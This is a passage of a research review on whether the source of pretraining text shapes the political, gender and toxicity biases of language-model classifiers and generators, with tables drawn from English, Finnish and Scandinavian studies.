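Feng and colleagues reported that left-leaning models performed better on hate speech against groups such as Black and LGBTQ+ people, and right-leaning models on hate speech against men and white people. They also published precision and recall for each targeted group. The table shows these figures for the hateful texts, averaged separately for the two left-leaning models and the two right-leaning ones.

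| Target group | Accuracy: left | Accuracy: right | Recall: left | Recall: right | Precision: left | Precision: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 88.4 | 85.8 | 86.3 | 81.6 | 77.8 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.1 | 88.7 | 84.0 | 83.9 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Muslims | 89.9 | 89.0 | 85.8 | 87.4 | 81.4 | 78.1 |
| Women | 87.1 | 86.2 | 76.5 | 78.8 | 79.3 | 75.7 |
| Men | 85.9 | 85.3 | 72.4 | 74.1 | 78.7 | 76.1 |
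| White people | 85.7 | 86.6 | 74.1 | 72.8 | 78.2 | 81.5 |
| Christians | 87.7 | 88.6 | 74.1 | 80.6 | 81.9 | 80.4 |

The right-leaning models found as much of the hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people, and slightly more of that against Muslims and women. They were less accurate because they marked more harmless texts about these groups as hateful. A moderator using such a model would remove more ordinary posts about these groups, but would not miss more of the abuse against them.

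For white people, the pattern was reversed, with the right-leaning models raising fewer false alarms and missing slightly more hate speech. For men, the model trained on right-leaning news was the most accurate of the four, and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts was the least accurate.

Recall differed most clearly for hate speech against Christians. Both left-leaning models found 74% of it, while the right-leaning models found 79% and 82%. The published percentages imply about 355 hateful texts about Christians, so the left-leaning models missed about 23 more on average. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance in which texts were chosen, but pretraining the models again might change it.

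### Ten outlets, few articles

Feng and colleagues report that, in detecting misinformation, left-leaning models were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones, while right-leaning models did the opposite. The evidence for this is weaker than for hate speech. The published accuracies correspond to whole numbers of articles, which shows that there were few articles and suggests that each model was run only once. The totals below are derived from those numbers.

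| Outlet | Articles | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 185 | 87.6 | 84.9 | 89.2 | 90.8 |
| NPR | 77 | 89.6 | 92.2 | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| All five left-leaning outlets | 607 | 87.5 | 86.3 | 88.6 | 88.5 |
| Fox News | 87 | 93.1 | 89.7 | 88.5 | 92.0 |
| Breitbart | 46 | 91.3 | 80.4 | 89.1 | 84.8 |
| All five right-leaning outlets | 222 | 91.4 | 89.6 | 87.8 | 90.5 |

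The averages differ in the direction the researchers described. On left-leaning outlets, the right-leaning models scored 1.6 points higher than the left-leaning ones, and on right-leaning outlets they scored 1.4 points lower. But the differences are small, about ten articles out of 607 and three out of 222. Results for individual outlets often don't fit the pattern. For example, the model trained on left-leaning Reddit posts was the best of the four on NPR and the worst on Breitbart.

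The articles from the ten outlets also cannot explain the overall scores. The model trained on right-leaning Reddit posts was the worst on the full test set of 5,911 texts, but it classified more of these 829 articles correctly than any other version. Its low overall score must therefore come from the other texts.

Combining the partisan models raised balanced accuracy on misinformation detection to 90.9%, two points above the original RoBERTa. The researchers attributed this gain to the variety of political perspectives, but they compared the combination only with single models, and combining models often helps even when they have no political differences.

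*Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News* (2024) reports a similar contrast, though finding one was not the study's aim. The researchers fine-tuned two models, a large RoBERTa and POLITICS, on the same articles to recognise political leaning. POLITICS, which had further pretraining on political news, made more errors towards the left and RoBERTa made more towards the right, so the researchers averaged the models' answers.

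### Bias that survives without pretraining

A year before the partisan experiment, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. When they altered or removed what RoBERTa had learned in pretraining, the biases of the finished classifiers hardly changed.

One of their tasks was to identify a person's occupation from an online biography with the pronouns removed. The dataset has more than 400,000 biographies in 28 occupations. The classifier recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female surgeons, with gender inferred from the original pronouns. The other task was to recognise toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Classifiers for this task tend to flag harmless comments containing words such as "gay".

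The researchers tried several ways of changing the model before fine-tuning:

- They replaced all its parameters with random ones, which amounts to skipping pretraining.
- They added random noise to the word embeddings.
- They used an existing method to remove the part of the embeddings associated with gender, and varied its strength.

The third method reduced the pretrained model's preference for "he" or "she" with particular occupations, as intended, but after fine-tuning the gap for surgeons was as large as before. A model without pretraining had nearly the same pattern of gaps across occupations as the pretrained one, with a correlation of 0.93. It was reasonably accurate (80.4%, compared with 86.3% with pretraining), so the comparison is fair. For toxic comments, the correlation was 0.64, but the comparison is less convincing because accuracy fell from 94.3% to 67.4% without pretraining.

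Steed and colleagues then estimated how much each stage contributed. In simplified form, their equation for occupations is

log(*R*she / *R*he) = β₀ + β₁*U* + β₂*π* + controls.

*R*she and *R*he are the recalls for women's and men's biographies in an occupation. *U* is the pretrained model's preference for "she" with that occupation, and *π* is the share of women's biographies among the labelled examples. A 10% increase in *π* was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of recalls. A change of 0.3 in *U*, about what the bias-reducing method produced for nurses, was associated with a difference of only 0.5% in that ratio. Pretraining mattered more for toxic comments than for biographies, but still less than the labelled examples did.

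The share of women is only a proxy for whatever in the biographies causes the gaps. When the team balanced the numbers of men and women in each occupation, the gaps stayed almost the same. For example, male and female surgeons may describe their work differently, and balancing their numbers would not change that.

Pretraining did have an effect in another experiment, in which the team removed every comment containing the identity words from the toxicity training set. The classifier without pretraining lost its original pattern of bias, but the pretrained one kept it, with a correlation of 0.93 between the old and new patterns. The pretrained model marked the word "gay" on its own as toxic although it had seen no labelled comment containing it, so the association must have come from the pretraining text.

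### Why the two findings are compatible

Steed and colleagues studied the total size of a classifier's bias, and Feng and colleagues studied how much it changes when the pretraining text changes. The hate speech results show that the total can be large even when the change is small. The model trained on left-leaning news scored 91.6% on texts about Asians and 85.6% on texts about men, a gap of six points. All four partisan models did better on texts about Asians than on texts about men. The four models scored within two points of each other for every group except men, where the range was 3.2 points. The labelled examples, or the difficulty of the texts, evidently mattered more than the slant of the extra pretraining.

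Noise and the bias-reducing method altered only the word embeddings, whereas continued pretraining on partisan text adjusts every layer of the network. Fine-tuning on thousands of biased examples could restore the associations that the first two removed, but the labelled examples may not contradict those that partisan text adds.

This also fits the evidence that a remedy can last if it is applied to the whole model. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), researchers fine-tuned a model on one task with a bias-reducing method, then replaced its last layer and fine-tuned it normally on another task. According to Steed and colleagues, the first round of fine-tuning can reduce bias in the later task.

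The experiment with the removed comments suggests that a classifier relies mostly on labels where there are enough of them and on pretraining elsewhere. If so, inherited bias should be stronger in languages with few labelled texts, but neither team tested this by varying the number of labels. The English hate speech models learned from about 77,000 examples and the misinformation models from about 21,000, far more than most small languages have. Partisan pretraining is also unlikely to have very large effects. The 13-point gap in recall for rumours between FinBERT and mBERT is nearly twice the largest difference in recall that partisan text caused for any group, which is another reason to look for causes of that gap besides the two models' pretraining sources.

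### Changing one word in a sentence

Accuracy may differ between groups because texts about one group are harder to classify than texts about another. A counterfactual test avoids this problem by changing only the group mentioned in a text. For example, a sentiment classifier should give the same score to "The conversation with him was irritating" and "The conversation with her was irritating."

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023), in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, used such pairs in Chinese, English, German, Japanese and Spanish. The classifiers rated sentences from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). With *N* pairs, the measure of bias is the average difference:

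bias = (1/*N*) Σ [score with the majority or male term − score with the minority or female term]

A positive result means the classifier rates sentences about women or minorities lower. A value of 0.12, which is 3% of the possible range, would mean 12 in 100 reviews lose one star when they mention a minority.

The researchers compared three set-ups to find out where a bias came from:

| Set-up | Pretrained model | Labelled reviews |
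|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | BERT for the language | 200,000 in the language |
| Multilingual, local reviews | mBERT | 200,000 in the language |
| Multilingual, English reviews | mBERT | over 2 million in English |

Any change in bias between monolingual BERT and mBERT with the same reviews comes from the pretrained model, while any change when English reviews replace the local ones comes from the labels. The team trained each model five times and used the majority vote, because the bias varied a lot between runs even when accuracy did not.

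The multilingual models were usually more biased, more often because of the pretrained model than because of the English reviews. Bias increased most in German. With German reviews, mBERT often gave sentences about immigrant groups the lowest rating, while German BERT did not. In Spanish, by contrast, most of the increase in bias against immigrants came from the English reviews. Bias against minorities changed little in Japanese or English. The average did not favour the minority in any language.

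mBERT showed more gender bias than the monolingual model in English, Chinese and Japanese, where adjectives do not change with gender, and less in German and Spanish, which have gender agreement. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had predicted this pattern, reasoning that a multilingual model mixes languages that mark gender strongly with languages that do not. The bias was sometimes against men. In Japanese, the multilingual classifiers rated sentences about men lower, while the monolingual classifier had almost no gender bias.

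These results show that the choice of pretrained model can change a classifier's bias, but they don't show that the pretraining text caused the change. The researchers pointed to discriminatory content in multilingual pretraining data, which is a weak explanation for mBERT because it learned from Wikipedia. The cause could also be mBERT's shared capacity or its tokenizer, which the researchers also mentioned. In addition, the test sentences are short and artificial, unlike the 200-word reviews in the training data.

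Other studies differ on whether pretraining or fine-tuning contributes more to bias. *Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages* (2023) tested sentiment classifiers in Italian, Chinese, English, Hebrew and Spanish. The classifiers tended to favour the groups dominant in each language's culture, and multilingual fine-tuning increased the differences between groups more than multilingual pretraining did. In *Bias Beyond English* (2023), pretrained models were much less biased than an older kind of classifier without pretraining, so pretraining is not harmful in itself.

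### Politicians' names in six languages

Recent work has moved from fine-tuning encoders to prompting general models. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 news sentences and asked seven models how each sentence portrayed the person. They did this in six languages and collected nearly 25 million answers.

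For each sentence, the researchers calculated the entropy of the labels, which is zero if every name gets the same label and rises as the labels become more mixed. All 42 combinations of model and language gave inconsistent labels. The models tended to label politicians of the left and centre more positively and those of the right and far right more negatively. The effect was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Arabic, Chinese and Russian, and stronger in larger models. Replacing the real names with invented ones made the labels more consistent and usually a little more accurate, so a developer can reduce this bias without new pretraining.

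Aya, a model trained for multilingual use, was more biased in Arabic, Chinese and Russian than the other models. Elbouanani and colleagues suggested that this was because much of its training data was translated from English and other large languages. The comparison does not prove this explanation, since Aya differs from the other models in many ways. If they are right, the translated corpora that developers now make for smaller languages could introduce foreign political slants.

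The training data of most such models are secret, but *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines three models whose data are public. The pretraining corpora contained between 1.7 and 2.6 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones, although about 95% of documents had no clear leaning. Across eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the models' positions correlated with those in the data at 0.88. This is consistent with models inheriting bias from their data, but the positions in the different corpora were very similar, so the study cannot show that different text would have produced a different model.

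### No such experiment in a small language

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have pretrained models on different political sources within a language that has a small corpus. The closest work measures the political leanings of existing models. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) applied a 62-statement test in many languages. The average position was slightly left of centre in Afrikaans (−1.0), slightly right of centre in Amharic (1.2), and indistinguishable from zero in Nepali. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that answers shifted with the language of the prompt. For example, they were more centrist or right-leaning in Slovenian and Romanian than in English. Its explanations include cultural assumptions in the training text, but also the wording of the translations and the models' weaker command of some languages.

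Classification errors can favour one political side in these languages too. *Read Between the Lines* (2025) tested general models on Bangla news and found that they tended to classify ambiguous articles as favourable to the government. The pretraining text may have caused this, but the models might also have missed criticism that a Bangladeshi reader would notice.

Direct follow-ups to the partisan experiment have used only English. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reuses its hate speech data, but gives a general model a political persona in the prompt instead of pretraining it further. It cites the shortage of multilingual hate speech data covering several target groups as one reason for using only English. *Beyond Ideological Similarity* (2026) does use continued pretraining, and one of its tests uses articles from publishers that are absent from both the pretraining and fine-tuning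 data.

A shortage of raw text need not prevent this test. The partisan Reddit corpora had only about 35 and 47 million tokens, estimated from their published post counts and average post lengths. The parliamentary records in the Maltese corpus would make two corpora of similar size if researchers could divide the speeches by party. Labelled data would be harder to find, because the test needs enough examples for each group or outlet to detect a difference of one or two points. The available evidence for Finnish and neighbouring languages concerns gender and toxicity in existing models.

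## Gender and toxicity in Finnish and other Nordic models

Researchers have tested Finnish, Norwegian, Swedish and Danish models for gender stereotypes and toxic language by having them fill in missing words or generate text freely. Nearly all the models produced stereotypes, and neither monolingual nor multilingual models were consistently better. In a Norwegian experiment, the scores changed with the source of the pretraining text. But none of these tests involved a classifier, and experiments in English and Spanish suggest that such scores poorly predict how a classifier will behave.

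### FinGPT's corpus and its toxicity filter

The seven FinGPT models generate Finnish text and have 186 million to 13 billion parameters. In *FinGPT*, Luukkonen, Komulainen and colleagues (2023) gave some sources extra weight by repeating them. The weighted corpus has 38 billion tokens, and each model trained on 300 billion, or about eight passes through it. The last column gives the number of passes multiplied by each source's weight.

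| Source | Share before weighting | Weight | Share after | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Fi (web pages) | 38.5% | 1 | 34.4% | 8 |
| mC4 (web pages) | 22.4% | 1 | 20.0% | 8 |
| Parsebank (web pages) | 16.9% | 1.5 | 22.7% | 12 |
| Suomi24 forum | 9.9% | 1 | 8.9% | 8 |
| E-books | 6.5% | 1 | 5.8% | 8 |
| Newspaper and other Finnish sites | 2.8% | 1 | 2.5% | 8 |
| News agency STT | 1.1% | 2 | 1.9% | 16 |
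| Yle news | 0.8% | 2 | 1.4% | 16 |
| Wikipedia | 0.4% | 3 | 1.0% | 24 |
| Lönnrot (out-of-copyright books) | 0.4% | 3 | 1.0% | 24 |
| Reddit | 0.4% | 1 | 0.3% | 8 |

Weighting the sources hardly changed the mixture. The three web collections supply about 77% of the text with or without weighting. Suomi24 supplies about 9%, compared with a third of FinBERT's training examples. In *Pretraining Large Language Models for Finnish*, Luukkonen (2025) wrote that the team had overlooked how often the Wikipedia text would be repeated. This repetition may explain why the 13-billion-parameter model did worse than the 8-billion one on Finnish tasks.

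The team published the share of text that its toxicity filter removed from each source it screened, but not a toxicity score for each source. The filter is a version of FinBERT fine-tuned on English comments with toxicity labels, machine-translated into Finnish. It removed 23% of CC-Fi and 1% to 5% of the other screened sources. The team did not apply it to news, Wikipedia or the Lönnrot books. CC-Fi probably lost so much because, unlike the other two web collections, it had not already been filtered for obscenity.

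Suomi24 therefore lost at most 5% of its text. This figure does not measure how much rumour the corpus contains, because the filter detects insults and threats rather than false claims.

The filter is also a classifier and may be biased. English toxicity classifiers tend to flag harmless texts about minorities, and if this filter does the same, it removed such texts along with the abusive ones. Luukkonen and colleagues do not break down the removed texts in a way that would show whether it did.

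### Testing for gender without "he" and "she"

Many English tests for gender bias compare the probabilities of "he" and "she" after an occupation. Finnish has one pronoun, *hän*, for both, and its nouns, adjectives and verbs have no grammatical gender. A Finnish test therefore has to use first names or words such as *mies* ("man") and *nainen* ("woman").

Luukkonen and colleagues used names. They had the largest Finnish-only model complete sentences of the form "The name of the [occupation] was", and counted a name as male or female if at least 95% of the people who have it are of that gender. They then compared the results with 2020 employment figures from Statistics Finland. These are some of the 44 occupations:

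| Occupation | Men among workers | Men among generated names |
|---|---|---|
| Plumber | 98% | 100% |
| Registered nurse | 9% | 4% |
| Study adviser | 29% | 1% |
| Physician | 39% | 85% |
| Bank worker | 22% | 84% |
| Office cleaner | 17% | 68% |
| Secretary | 13% | 78% |
| Estate agent | 61% | 47% |

The researchers concluded that the model broadly reflected the real distribution. That is true of the most segregated occupations, but across the full list the model also leans towards male names. Averaged over the 44 occupations, 48% of the workers are men, while 62% of the model's names are male. The model gave mostly male names to 10 of the 24 occupations in which women are the majority, but mostly female names to only one of the 20 in which men are the majority (estate agents).

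Some of these errors come from the Finnish job titles. The test used *yleissihteeri* for "secretary", but in everyday Finnish the word means a secretary-general, such as the head of the United Nations. The title for a store manager, *myymäläesimies*, ends in the word for "man". The title for a physician, *yleislääkäri*, has no such ending, so that result needs another explanation. Perhaps the training text includes much writing from when fewer doctors were women, or names male doctors more often than female ones.

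A Finnish classifier can still be biased by gender, even though Finnish pronouns do not mark it. The English classifier that recognised male surgeons more often than female ones had no pronouns in its input. A Finnish classifier could also pick up clues to gender from names, family words or the way people describe their work.

### More toxic text from larger models

To test toxicity, the team prompted each model with only the marker that separates documents, so that it could write about anything, and then labelled the output with the toxicity classifier. The table includes two earlier Finnish models by Hatanpää, whose training text had not been filtered for toxicity.

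| Model | Toxic texts |
|---|---|
| Hatanpää, small | 5.4% |
| Hatanpää, largest | 5.2% |
| FinGPT, 186 million parameters | 1.7% |
| FinGPT, 881 million | 2.0% |
| FinGPT, 2.8 billion | 2.3% |
| FinGPT, 13 billion | 2.4% |

The filter is a likely reason for FinGPT's lower rates, although the two projects differed in other ways. The comparison also favours FinGPT, because the same classifier both filtered its training text and scored its output. If the classifier misses a certain kind of abuse, that abuse stays in the training text and goes uncounted in the model's output. The researchers checked a small sample of the labels by hand.

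Within the FinGPT family, toxicity rose with each increase in model size, by about 40% from the smallest model to the largest. This may be because larger models are better at reproducing the less common kinds of text in their corpus.

Luukkonen and colleagues also built a multilingual model, BLUUMI, by continuing the pretraining of BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters and covers 46 languages, on 44 billion tokens, of which 20% were Finnish. BLUUMI scored roughly ten points higher than the best Finnish-only model on FIN-bench. They published no gender or toxicity results for it, which could have shown whether training on other languages makes a difference in these areas.

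A test of whether models prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers did include BLUUMI. All the models did poorly, and their scores were within one standard deviation of each other. None of them had been trained to follow instructions, so low scores were to be expected.

In 2025, Luukkonen called the models and their evaluations "somewhat outdated". By then, the group had trained Poro 34B on Finnish, English and program code, and the Viking models on more Nordic and European languages. Repeating the name test on these models would show whether they also lean towards men when Finnish is only part of the training text.

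### Completing sentences about women and men

Touileb and Nozza (2022), in *Measuring Harmful Representations in Scandinavian Language Models*, tested nine monolingual models with 750 templates, such as "The women dream of being ___". They measured harm with HONEST, the share of completions that appear in a lexicon of offensive words. They also translated the completed sentences into English and used Perspective, an automatic service, to check whether each one attacked someone's identity.

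The table leaves out two models that mostly filled the gaps with punctuation and so got misleadingly low scores. The last two columns are shares of all the sentences.

| Model | Pretraining text | Offensive words, top 20 completions | Toxic, about women | Toxic, about men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorBERT | news, Wikipedia | 2.6% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| NorBERT2 | library collection, web | 1.6% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
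| NB-BERT | library collection | 0.7% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| NB-BERT-large | library collection | 2.4% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| SwedishBERT | Wikipedia, books, news, official texts, forums | 3.1% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| SwedishMegatron | newspapers, web | 2.9% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| DanishBERT | web, Wikipedia, forums, subtitles | 3.4% | 3.2% | 0.7% |

In all nine models, sentences about women were toxic more often than sentences about men. The toxic words found with the lexicon differed more in kind than in amount. Words connected with prostitution were usually more common in sentences about women, and general terms of abuse were more common in sentences about men.

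Touileb and Nozza saw no effect of the pretraining text, since models trained only on news and Wikipedia were no less harmful than the others. NorBERT, for example, tied with DanishBERT for the most toxic sentences overall. But the models also differ in language, size and design, which could have hidden an effect of the source. NB-BERT-large produced more than three times as many offensive words as NB-BERT, though both were trained on the same collection.

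The lexicon adds some uncertainty because its Scandinavian versions were generated automatically from an Italian original, and Touileb and Nozza found ambiguous and wrong entries in the Norwegian one. Translation seems to have been a smaller problem, since Perspective gave 97% of SwedishBERT's sentences the same label in Swedish as in English.

### One Norwegian design, five sources

Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues (2023) provide a better test of the effect of corpus source in *NorBench*. They pretrained the Norwegian encoder NorBERT3 separately on each of five text collections and once on all five combined. They measured the models' offensive completions and the genders they associated with occupations.

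The occupation scores come from *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data* (Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2023). Their method hides the subject of sentences such as "[The woman] works as a nurse" and adds up the probabilities a model gives to male and to female words. An occupation counts as balanced if each gender gets between 45% and 55%. The descriptive score is the share of occupations that the model puts in the same group (mostly women, mostly men or balanced) as the official statistics. The normative score is the share that the model treats as balanced, whatever the statistics show.

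| Pretraining text | Words | Descriptive | Normative | Offensive words, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 180 million | 50.4% | 16.0% | 0.82% |
| News | 1.7 billion | 49.8% | 14.0% | 1.25% |
| Norwegian Colossal Corpus (mixed) | 6.9 billion | 48.8% | 12.6% | 0.28% |
| National Library texts | 660 million | 38.2% | 12.3% | 0.26% |
| Web pages | 15 billion | 39.3% | 11.7% | 0.38% |
| All five | 25 billion | 39.4% | 13.6% | 0.55% |

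Changing the source of the training text changed the descriptive score by up to 12 points. This difference is substantial because a model can score about a third without distinguishing between occupations. On British statistics, a large RoBERTa scored 34.6%, apparently by linking every occupation to women. The Wikipedia, news and mixed models scored well above that level, while the web and library models scored only slightly above it. A high descriptive score means that a model matches an unequal labour market, so it is not a sign of fairness.

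The news model produced the most offensive words, and the web model produced some of the fewest. One possible reason is that newspapers report crime and the lexicon includes words for crimes. Another is that Samuel and colleagues had filtered the web pages. They trained only one model per source, so small differences between these low percentages may be due to chance.

The same models provide more evidence that matching the source to the task helps. Pretraining on news alone substantially improved sentiment analysis of reviews from Norwegian news outlets.

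### Monolingual against multilingual models

Samuel and colleagues ran the same tests on existing models, which allows a direct comparison in Norwegian.

| Model | Languages | Descriptive | Normative | Offensive, first word | Offensive, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 104 | 41.9% | 24.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| XLM-R-base | 100 | 37.0% | 16.6% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| XLM-R-large | 100 | 46.6% | 19.2% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
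| NorBERT | 1 | 39.3% | 16.2% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| NB-BERT-large | 1 | 40.9% | 11.4% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| NorBERT3-base | 1 | 39.4% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| NorBERT3-large | 1 | 42.7% | 13.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The older Norwegian models produced more offensive words among their top 20 completions than the multilingual models did, and the newer Norwegian models produced fewer. How a team trained its model and prepared the text seems to matter more than how many languages the model covers.

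mBERT had the highest normative score of all the models, but this may be an artefact. Samuel and colleagues found that it linked occupations strongly to men, and warned that the metric can reward a model that leans towards one gender.

### Finnish in EuroGEST

In *EuroGEST*, Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025) tested 24 multilingual text-generation models in 30 European languages. They machine-translated English sentences, such as "I am emotional", that are linked to 16 stereotypes. The Finnish set has 3,257 sentences. When two translators checked 100 of them, neither could tell the speaker's gender from the grammar of any sentence.

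To add gender, the researchers put each Finnish sentence in quotation marks and followed it with *mies sanoi* ("the man said") or *nainen sanoi* ("the woman said"). If *m* and *f* are the average log-probabilities per token of the two versions, the preference for the masculine one is

*r* = e^*m* / (e^*m* + e^*f*).

A value of 0.5 means no preference. A model may prefer *mies* everywhere simply because the word is more common, so Rowe and colleagues divided the average *r* for masculine stereotypes by the average for feminine ones. A result above 1 means the model follows the stereotypes.

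In every language, including Finnish, all the models preferred the masculine version more strongly for masculine stereotypes than for feminine ones. Across languages, the models most strongly associated women with beauty, empathy and neatness, and men with leadership, strength, toughness and professionalism. Three of the 16 stereotypes, including the idea that women are weak, had little or no effect.

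Stereotyping increased with model size in every model family, and instruction tuning did not reliably reduce it. It was generally stronger in languages that a model officially supports. Rowe and colleagues think more capable models learn such patterns better. If so, a good Finnish-only model might stereotype more than a multilingual model with weak Finnish, but the study included no monolingual models. The stereotypes may also fit English-speaking countries better than Finland.

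Most languages without grammatical gender have no gender bias benchmarks of their own, according to *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026), which introduces benchmarks for translation to and from Basque. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) measures gender associations in Estonian, which also has one pronoun for both genders, using word vectors trained on web pages and Wikipedia.

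### Do these scores predict a classifier's bias?

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, addressed this question with word vectors. They measured bias in the vectors with a common test called WEAT, which compares the directions of words. For a word *w* and two lists, such as career words *A* and family words *B*, the association is

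*s*(*w*) = average cos(*w*, *a*) − average cos(*w*, *b*).

WEAT adds up *s* for male words, subtracts the total for female words and scales the result. A high score means male words are closer to career words and female words are closer to family words.

The researchers made the vectors more or less biased, either by changing the training text or by moving the finished vectors. They then used each version to train systems to detect hate speech in English and Spanish, and to work out whom an English pronoun refers to. If WEAT predicted bias in these systems, its score should have risen and fallen with the gaps in precision and recall between groups.

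WEAT did not correlate consistently with the system's bias across tasks and languages. For English pronouns, the correlation was moderate with only one of the two kinds of vector. For English hate speech, WEAT correlated positively with the recall gap when the researchers adjusted the vectors after training, and negatively when they changed the training text. The overall Spanish results showed no positive correlation.

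Part of the problem was a mismatch between the two measurements. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis using words from the tasks. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed near zero for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that results for language models also depended on the data. One bias score had correlated strongly with a classifier's bias, but it explained only 2.5% of the variation when the researchers measured it on a different dataset.

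The Finnish and Scandinavian tests use short, artificial sentences unlike the texts a classifier would receive, so their scores are especially weak evidence about classifiers. Rowe and colleagues also caution that such tests cannot predict whether a model will discriminate in a specific use.

The Norwegian models come closest to allowing a direct test of whether the pretraining source changes a classifier's gender bias as well as the words the model predicts. Samuel and colleagues have already fine-tuned all five single-source versions on the same labelled reviews. The test would involve running those sentiment classifiers on pairs of reviews that differ only in whether they mention a man or a woman.
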